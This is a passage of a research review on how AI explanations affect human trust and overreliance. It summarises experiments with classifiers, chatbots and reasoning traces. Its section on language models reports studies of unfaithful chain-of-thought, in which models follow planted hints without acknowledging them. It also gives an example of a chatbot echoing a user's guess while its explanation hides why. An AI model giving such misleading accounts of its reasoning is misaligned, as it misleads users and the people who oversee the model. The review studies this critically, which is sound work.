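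*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which means that one accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in the other. People who used the AI's explanations to decide tended to report more reliance, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less.

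These figures probably understate the connection between trust and behaviour. Each person in the symptom study made only one decision that counted, and a single yes-or-no choice is a crude measure of readiness to take advice. Someone who trusts the system may still reject one suggestion because they recognise the symptoms from their own illness. However, people completed the questionnaires after making their final choice, so some may have reported more trust because they had just followed the advice. That would make the correlation stronger than the influence of trust on behaviour.

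Some of the gap between reported trust and behavior is real because, as Lee and See's model predicts, people do not always act on their trust. Asking people how much they trust a system and observing whether they accept its advice are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

### Measuring trust when little is at stake

In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux raise a more basic objection. They identify vulnerability, positive expectations and an attitude as three elements in the usual definition of trust. As *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) summarises their argument, researchers should speak of confidence instead of trust when people are not vulnerable, and people without positive expectations are showing distrust.

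In many studies, participants have little at stake. The people who watched a self-driving car approach a pedestrian rated the scene 89 out of 100 for risk, but they were in no danger themselves and received £1.50 however much they trusted the car. The people in the symptom study made decisions about a patient in a written case, not about their own health. Researchers can pay a bonus for right answers, but losing a small bonus matters much less than losing a day's work or missing a serious illness.

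The objection matters more because people's behaviour seems to depend on the stakes. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on a system when a right answer is worth the effort of checking. Someone may accept an AI's opinion on whether a tweet is cheerful without much thought, but carefully read an email it drafted before sending it to her boss. Experiments with trivial tasks may therefore overestimate how often people accept bad advice on serious ones. They may also miss people who avoid AI when the decision matters.

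The choice of participants adds to the problem. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants were crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) or other members of the public, and nearly half of the studies used tasks outside the participants' expertise. Such studies can show how people handle advice on unfamiliar tasks, which is a common situation, but the results may not apply to experts such as radiologists, who have more to lose and more knowledge to help them spot errors.

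### Appropriate and warranted trust

Even researchers who agree that trust should be accurate define accuracy differently. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate trust. Some researchers compare how well a person thinks a system performs with how well it actually does. Others look only at actions, and call trust appropriate if people follow right recommendations and reject wrong ones. Under the second definition, a study can report on appropriate trust without asking anyone whether they trust the system. Mehrotra and colleagues sort the definitions by whether they concern beliefs, intentions or actions, so that readers can see such differences.

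Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when it is calibrated. Scharowski and colleagues explain that, by the same reasoning, distrust of an untrustworthy system is also warranted. Explanations of AI systems should therefore increase trust in good systems and distrust in bad ones.

One trust score from one system cannot show whether trust is warranted. Someone who trusts every system will seem well calibrated if the experimenter happens to use a good one. Researchers have to vary the system's quality and measure how much trust changes with it, which Lee and See call resolution. The video study did this, and average trust in the chatbot fell from 4.57 out of 7 when it answered correctly to 2.00 when it made absurd mistakes, such as calling the sky brown. People noticed those mistakes, but it is harder to know whether they would notice a plausible mistake in a tax calculation, which is closer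 to the situations in which misplaced trust does damage.

Most behavioural measures also need a right answer, and Raees and Papangelis point out that there often isn't one for the output of generative AI. If a job applicant asks a chatbot for a covering letter and rewrites half of it, there is no correct letter to judge her changes against. A researcher could count the sentences she kept, but that would reflect her taste in prose as much as her trust in the chatbot.

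## Experiments with explanations from classifiers and scoring systems

Until language models became common, most experiments on explanations used classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as genuine and fake, or scoring systems, which produce a number such as a grade or a price. The tasks these systems perform usually have a right answer, so researchers can check whether an explanation helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. But at first, researchers often just asked people how much they trusted the system.

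### Explanations and reported trust

In an early experiment from 2007, Wang and Benbasat found that "how", "why" and "trade-off" explanations strengthened different beliefs about a shopping adviser. Wang's 2005 doctoral thesis, *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents*, reports the same effects for "how" and "why" explanations. Wang also analysed shoppers' written accounts of using the adviser and found that their trust depended partly on whether it behaved as they expected. Shoppers' beliefs about the adviser could improve whether or not it recommended the right camera.

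In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied expectations directly, using real grades. Students on a large online course marked each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for harsh, lenient or careless markers. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to see one of three versions of their result. The first gave the grade and said only that it came from their peers. The second added a paragraph on how the algorithm corrected for bias. The third also showed the original marks and how the algorithm had changed them.

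The students had graded their own essays beforehand, and Kizilcec counted a grade as disappointing if it was more than two points below the student's own. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What students saw | Disappointing grade | Other grades |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

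Among students who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others. Explaining the procedure removed this gap, but it returned when students were also shown the original marks. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Students who saw the original marks said they understood the system less well than those who saw only the procedure, which gives some support to the idea that the figures confused them.

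Six groups averaging 17 people are weak evidence for the rule often drawn from this result, that designers should give some transparency but not too much. About two-fifths of the reduction in the gap came from lower trust among the other students, and that drop may be due to chance. The trust score also included a question about how well students understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score just by being clear.

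Kizilcec's experiment also can't show whether the explanation made trust more accurate. Some disappointed students had presumably overrated a weak essay, while others may have received unfair marks that the algorithm failed to correct. Both groups read the same reassuring paragraph, though only the first had good reason to be reassured.

### Three ways an explanation might work

Researchers have proposed three main ways that explanations affect people's reliance on AI. Explanations may help people follow the system's reasoning and notice when it goes wrong. They may also persuade people, who take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and pay little attention to what it says. Finally, people may be able to check advice but often decide that it isn't worth the effort, in which case an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier.

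These mechanisms predict different behaviour:

| Mechanism | Effect on right advice | Effect on wrong advice | Effect of an empty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People accept more | People accept less | None |
| Persuasion | People accept more | People accept more | Same as a real explanation |
| Cost of checking | People accept as much or more | People accept less, if checking becomes easier | None |

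In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether empty explanations affect users' trust in a program that recommends food. They drew on research in social psychology which found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason contains no information. Thirty people used the program with real explanations, empty ones or none. Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations could produce levels of trust similar to real ones, as we would expect if explanations work by persuasion. But with about ten people in each group, the study was too small to detect anything but a very large difference between the two.

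Other researchers found that the content of an explanation does matter. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier whose explanations made either good or little sense to a human. People who saw the weak explanations underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had watched it work. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Some people also saw plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked, and they followed its advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

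Explanations can lower trust as well as raise it, which would be surprising if they simply persuaded people to trust a system. Nourani and colleagues' result doesn't clearly show that explanations improve understanding either. Their participants read the reasons and formed a less accurate view of the system, because a classifier can be right for reasons that look odd to a person.

### Seeing how a model works

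Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested understanding more thoroughly. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same model estimates, but only some saw the formula behind the estimates. The simplest formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while a longer one used eight facts about the apartment instead of two.

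People who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates, so they understood it. This understanding had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the model on ordinary apartments. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not adjust for this unusual combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its estimate far too high. People who saw the formula could have worked out what had gone wrong, but they corrected the estimate less than people who did not see it. This happened in both the first experiment and the second, which used prices closer to the American average.

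In the third experiment, the difference disappeared. This time people had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, which may have made them notice the odd layout. A fourth experiment tested this idea by warning some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, corrections were again smaller for those who saw the formula, but seeing the formula made no significant difference among people who were warned.

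Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula gave people too much to read, so they overlooked the apartment itself. Persuasion is a weaker explanation, because people who saw the formula did not follow the model's ordinary estimates more closely. The results suggest that an explanation may take up attention people need to spot a mistake. The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers inferred this from the effect of the warning and did not measure what people looked at.

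### When the AI is no better than the user

By 2020 several teams had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in nearly all these studies was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87.0 per cent, and people with the AI's help 74.6 per cent. When the AI is that much better, an explanation can improve results just by making people follow the AI more often.

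Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the answer for reviews, and was a short written argument for logic questions.

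On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised this to 89 per cent, better than either the person or the AI alone. When people also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88 per cent of the time, so the explanations brought no benefit. Explanations brought no significant benefit on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

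On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects cancelled out in the overall figures. This pattern would be expected if explanations persuade people to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is right, and the experiment is the strongest evidence for that in this line of research.

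On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations of the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. They could learn this because they found out after each review whether they had been right. Explanations may therefore be less persuasive where users can spot errors themselves and get quick feedback, which is seldom possible for, say, a bank clerk deciding on a loan.

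The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer alongside the evidence for the AI's answer. In a pilot study with beer reviews, this hurt people's performance less when the AI was wrong, but also helped less when it was right. For the main study, they added a version that showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. In those cases, people who saw this version agreed with the AI less often than people who always saw one side, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

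### Making people think first

If people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence, a better explanation may not help unless something makes them read it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed a method from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

In one study, researchers analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose something to replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of cases. In the ordinary versions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

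The table shows what people did about the main ingredient when the AI had got it wrong.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI at all. It also did not improve results across all the meals, where people identified the right ingredient 56 per cent of the time with an immediate explanation and 57 per cent with forcing. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that forcing offset its gain on wrong advice by lowering accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72 per cent with an immediate explanation to 67 per cent.

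Average trust was 3.91 out of 5 with immediate explanations and 3.72 with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. People who reported more trust were more likely to accept the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong, but not when it was right. Those who liked the system more also tended to perform worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose the design its users rated highest could therefore be choosing the one that misled them most.

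Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the success rate for finding both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy mental effort. Among people who enjoy it less, the rate rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which may be due to chance. Both groups improved at the easier task of identifying the ingredient.

Every version with an AI included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations caused the overreliance. People might have accepted just as many wrong suggestions without them. The experiment does show that the same explanation can have different effects depending on when people see it.

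Experts should be better able to use an explanation, because they know what a sensible reason looks like. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw a map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

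The researchers also built biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients simply because they were 80 or older. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that may be due to chance. The maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the disease, which was a clue to the bias, but they rarely kept clinicians from being misled. This is evidence against the idea that explanations reliably protect people, even experts, by helping them understand a model. The study also gives little support to the idea that explanations persuade people to accept a model's errors, because the maps did not make the biased models more harmful.

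### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain these failures more optimistically in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so people who skip the explanation may be making a reasonable choice about how to use their time.

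To vary the effort, the researchers asked 731 people across five studies which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80 per cent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

In small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the drawn route made no difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. The researchers had also expected it to help in medium-sized mazes, but found no clear effect there. They suggest those mazes were not hard enough, which may be true, but the theory gives no way to determine in advance how hard a task has to be for the route to help.

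The researchers then made the same information harder to use by giving some people the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. These people accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the route drawn, and about as many as people who got no explanation. When they instead coloured the drawn route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit.

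People also relied less on wrong advice when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last study, they put a higher financial value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to read. These results fit well with the idea that people weigh the effort of checking the advice.

The results for written directions are also evidence against the idea that any explanation persuades people by making a system seem competent. People given the directions did not accept more wrong exits than they did with no explanation. But the researchers had deliberately removed much of what might persuade people. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", stressed that people could reject them, and gave everyone practice rounds in which the AI made mistakes. Their result shows that persuasion can be avoided, but not that it is rare in ordinary products.

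A more important limit is that a maze route is a complete proof, because a line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall must be right. Few explanations of AI decisions are like this. A bank's program might give an applicant's short credit history as its reason for refusing a loan. A clerk could confirm that the history is short, but that wouldn't show whether the applicant would have repaid. Making such an explanation easier to read would not make the decision easier to check.

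Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from whether people could use an explanation to check the answer. Drawn routes helped because they made this possible. Highlighted words only supported an answer, so they could more easily persuade people whether or not it was correct. The apartment formula contained what people needed to find the error, but they first had to notice the odd layout, and the formula seems to have made that harder.

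### Two experiments from 2026

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to measure the psychological steps between an explanation and a decision. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had most influenced the AI. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

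On average, each person changed 0.60 wrong answers to right ones and 1.00 right answers to wrong ones, so the advice did slight harm. Afterwards, people rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who found it more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and people who gave it higher ratings for competence and responsibility had made more harmful changes. After the researchers controlled for these two ratings, people who found the AI more transparent had made fewer harmful changes. The researchers conclude that explanations both help people resist bad advice and make them defer to it.

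The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanation. Its correlations with trust in the AI's competence (0.097) and with harmful changes (0.105) are not statistically significant, since with 200 people a correlation must reach about 0.14. The stronger correlations are between people's ratings and their behaviour, and the behaviour could have influenced the ratings. People who have just abandoned their own answer for the AI's have a motive to say that the AI was competent and partly responsible.

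The experiment therefore does not show that explanations increased overreliance. It does suggest that responsibility, which none of the three mechanisms includes, deserves more attention, because harmful changes were at least as closely related to holding the AI responsible as to thinking it competent. A manager who believes the software will be blamed has less reason to check its advice, even if checking is easy.

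The second experiment also examined Kizilcec's question of how people react when a system's decision goes against them. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

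Both explanations raised trust. On a seven-point scale, cognitive trust in the decision process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. In their review, Glikson and Woolley found almost no evidence on whether transparency affects emotional trust, so this result helps fill that gap. The larger rise in cognitive trust fits their view that explanations work mainly through judgement, but emotional trust also rose substantially.

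The researchers attribute 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust to people's feeling that the court respected them. This is a form of persuasion, but a more reasonable one than impressing people with empty words, because a court that explains itself does treat people better than one that does not, whatever the quality of the ruling.

In the court study, information about the particular outcome did not undo the benefit of explanation, unlike the original marks in Kizilcec's experiment. People's intention to appeal was 5.26 out of 7 with no explanation, 4.46 after reading how the AI worked and 4.33 after reading how it had reached its recommendation. The results may differ because Kizilcec's students had to interpret raw figures, while people in the court study read reasons. Another possible reason is that losing an imaginary case hurts less than getting a bad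 grade on a real course.

Appeals help courts correct their mistakes, so fewer appeals may not be a success. The reported results do not separate sound rulings from unsound ones. If explanations discourage appeals against both equally, some people will accept rulings they should have challenged. To test this, researchers would have to vary whether the AI's recommendation was justified and check whether explanations reduced appeals only when it was.

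### Disclosing that AI was used

A simpler form of transparency is to tell people that AI was involved. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and others who either admitted using AI for their work or said nothing about it. Participants consistently had less trust in those who admitted it.

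Such experiments measure trust in a person, which can fall while trust in the system stays the same. A student may think a chatbot marks essays well and still think less of a professor who uses one, because she expected him to read her essay himself. Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing AI use makes a person's conduct seem less legitimate, meaning less in line with how people think the job should be done. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the student may doubt the professor's integrity or benevolence without doubting anyone's ability, and explaining how the chatbot marks essays would not address that doubt.

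Disclosing AI use does not always reduce trust. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?*, a September 2026 overview, describes a review by Licenji and Hoxha of 47 studies on AI in the news. Readers showed no consistent reaction to AI involvement, and the ten studies that isolated the effect of disclosure found no consistent loss of trust. The overview also describes an experiment by Purcell and colleagues in which strangers exchanged messages and then decided how much real money to send each other. People sent as much to partners whose messages had an AI label as to other partners, and rated both equally trustworthy.

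The differences may depend on what people expect of the person who discloses using AI. A professor arguably has a duty to read her students' essays, but a stranger in a money game has no professional duty to write his own messages. What the AI did also matters, since a reporter who says that AI checked her spelling admits to much less than one who says that it wrote the article. Nielsen Norman Group cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which readers rated content lower in quality when they learned that AI had generated it.

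People who admit using AI may therefore be trusted less than those who use it and keep quiet. But Schilke and Reimann found that people lost even more trust when a third party revealed their use of AI than when they admitted it themselves. European Union rules that took effect in August 2026 require companies to disclose certain AI-generated content.

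## Experiments with explanations and reasoning from language models

Chatbots usually explain their answers, even when nobody asks. A classifier's explanation, such as a map of the areas of an X-ray that influenced it, is calculated from the classifier itself. A language model writes its explanation the way it writes everything else, by predicting what text should come next, so the explanation can be fluent and sensible without describing how the model reached its answer.

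Many recent models write a reasoning trace, which is long working that comes before the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the same model or a different one writes after the answer.

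### Whether explanations reflect how the answer arose

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (how sensible the explanation seems to a reader) and utility (whether it helps the reader achieve something). Users can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but they need access to the model's internal workings to judge faithfulness.

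Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, a faithful trace should mention the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of traces acknowledged the hint. Young also cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues that found lower rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

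These percentages are rough, because three methods of deciding whether a trace acknowledged the hint gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. They also depended more on a model's family and training than on its size, so they may not hold for newer models. More important for users, Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, which are the part most people read.

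*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without artificial planted hints, though less in models trained to reason at length. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine models often kept reasoning after they had in effect settled on an answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning given for opposite answers was almost as similar as the reasoning given for matching answers, except in GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed along with its answer.

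*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. Models presumably need them more for a long calculation than for a simple fact.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a model guesses the answer to a geometry problem and then writes a valid proof, anyone who follows the proof has good reason to accept the answer. Unfaithfulness is more harmful when it hides a reason for doubt. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a rash and says she thinks it is eczema. The chatbot agrees because of her remark, but its explanation discusses only the colour and position of the rash, so she mistakes a repetition of her own guess for a second opinion.

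Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT and interviewed them for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Nine of the 16 thought its responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Some thought so because the responses showed step-by-step working, others because they included sources.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

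*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people who saw a visual explanation of an AI's decision said they understood it better and trusted the AI more when a language model had added a written explanation. General information about how language models work seems to do less. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, found that it had no significant effect on trust or on people's confidence in their decisions about when to rely on a model. Neither result shows whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

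Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including those for wrong answers.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
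|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more of both the right and wrong answers, much as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

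The best format depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, people gave the right final answer 52.6 per cent of the time with sources alone and 51.5 per cent with both sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 69 per cent of the time with sources alone and 74 per cent with both. The two formats would do equally well if Theta were right about 57 per cent of the time. A company with an accurate system therefore has a good reason to include explanations, even though its users will catch fewer of the remaining errors.

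The reason the sources helped is less clear, since 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people found the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time if they opened a source, 24.2 per cent if they ignored the links and 19.5 per cent if there were no links. Careful people may be more likely both to open sources and to answer correctly, so these figures may exaggerate the benefit of reading the sources. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users of ordinary chatbots cannot assume.

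Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then gave populations of about 430 million for the continent and 213 million for Brazil, which is about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still accepted 69.7 per cent of them, compared with 83.3 per cent when it did not.

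### When the AI is missing information

A user may have information that the AI lacks, as when a manager has interviewed an applicant and the AI has only her application. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studied this situation with 752 people who played hiring managers.

The participants first made 20 decisions using ratings of each applicant's education and experience. They then made another 20 with an extra rating for personality fit, which they knew the AI could not see. Each time, they decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line, and a third saw that line and two more.

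| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 decisions | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, last 20 decisions | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it more often, even when they knew it lacked an important fact, and they benefited less from knowing that fact themselves. Extensive reasoning was no more persuasive than brief reasoning.

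Chen and colleagues describe the result as an increase in trust, but they measured agreement with the AI, and the effect is small. Agreement rose by four percentage points, which is less than one decision in 20, and the gain in accuracy shrank by about half a decision in 20. The smaller gain may partly reflect a better start, because seeing the AI's reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 decisions, when following the AI was a good policy, and this left less room to improve. Even with an effect this small, a firm that screened 10,000 applicants would make about 400 more decisions that matched the AI's.

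The AI's reasoning in this experiment could mislead people without containing a mistake, because it left out personality fit. Other evidence suggests that omissions are hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by an AI, with a picture, a description of the situation and the AI's reasoning. They had removed a step from some of the reasoning, and added a contradiction or an invented detail to some of the rest.

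| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Some people reported errors even in sound reasoning, so probably fewer than 39.4 per cent noticed the missing step. The share may be even lower in ordinary use, because the researchers asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but did not change how much they trusted the system. Omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning the researchers collected from six models.

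People who reported a flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning. Noticing errors may lower trust, or people who already agreed with the AI's moral verdict may have trusted it more and looked less hard for mistakes. Park and colleagues cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they could randomize who saw a flaw but not who noticed it.

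Asking another AI to check the reasoning only partly solves the problem. Missing steps were also the flaw that the six models detected least often, at rates between 30 and 68 per cent. In one test, a prompt targeting omissions raised detection to 90 per cent but also produced false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

### Arguments on one side and on both

Palod and colleagues tried to choose problems that people could not check for themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

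Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc argument for the answer, or post-hoc arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. They add in the introduction that both significantly increase false trust, which they define as the share of answers judged correct that are wrong. But false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3 per cent. It was 43.9 per cent with a one-sided explanation, 41.9 per cent with a trace and 40.9 per cent with arguments on both sides.

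The acceptance rates help to show what happened. The researchers report recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy, which is the share of all their judgements that were correct. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. It follows that:

*wrong answers accepted = 100% + recall − 2 × accuracy*

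With a trace, recall was 76.0 per cent and accuracy 60.4 per cent, so people accepted about 55 per cent of the wrong answers. The same calculation for each group gives:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 12 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 |
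| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Traces greatly increased acceptance of right answers and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different figures, with acceptance of wrong answers at 54 per cent whether people saw a trace or only the answer. The traces therefore seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, contrary to the abstract. The results for one-sided explanations fit the abstract better, because these explanations increased acceptance of both kinds of answer, though more for right answers than for wrong ones.

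Only the format that gave arguments on both sides clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way. The fall from 53 to 47 per cent could easily be due to chance.

Traces may have helped partly because confusing ones warned people that an answer might be wrong. People judged 86.7 per cent of the answers to be correct when they rated the trace as helpful, but only 35.6 per cent when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were right more often with traces they found unhelpful (66.7 per cent) than with those they found helpful (55.8 per cent). However, people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

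If confusion is a useful warning, making traces easier to read could have a drawback. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on mathematical questions. The researchers turned traces into interactive diagrams, and 18 people understood the reasoning better and with less effort than when they read the raw text. The study did not test whether the diagrams helped people notice wrong answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the summaries seem to have helped people less than the longer traces, though the difference may be due to chance.

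People liked the one-sided explanations best, although these had the weakest connection to how the AI, DeepSeek-R1, reached its answers. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them after seeing DeepSeek-R1's answers. People said that the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for reasoning traces.

An earlier experiment also gives limited support for showing both sides. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 crowd workers to check factual claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. People who read the explanations worked faster than those who used the search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing explanations for and against each claim reduced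 this overreliance, but people were not significantly more accurate than with a search engine. Showing search results and explanations together was no better than showing search results alone, so Si and colleagues warn against reading explanations instead of the sources.

### Putting the evidence within reach

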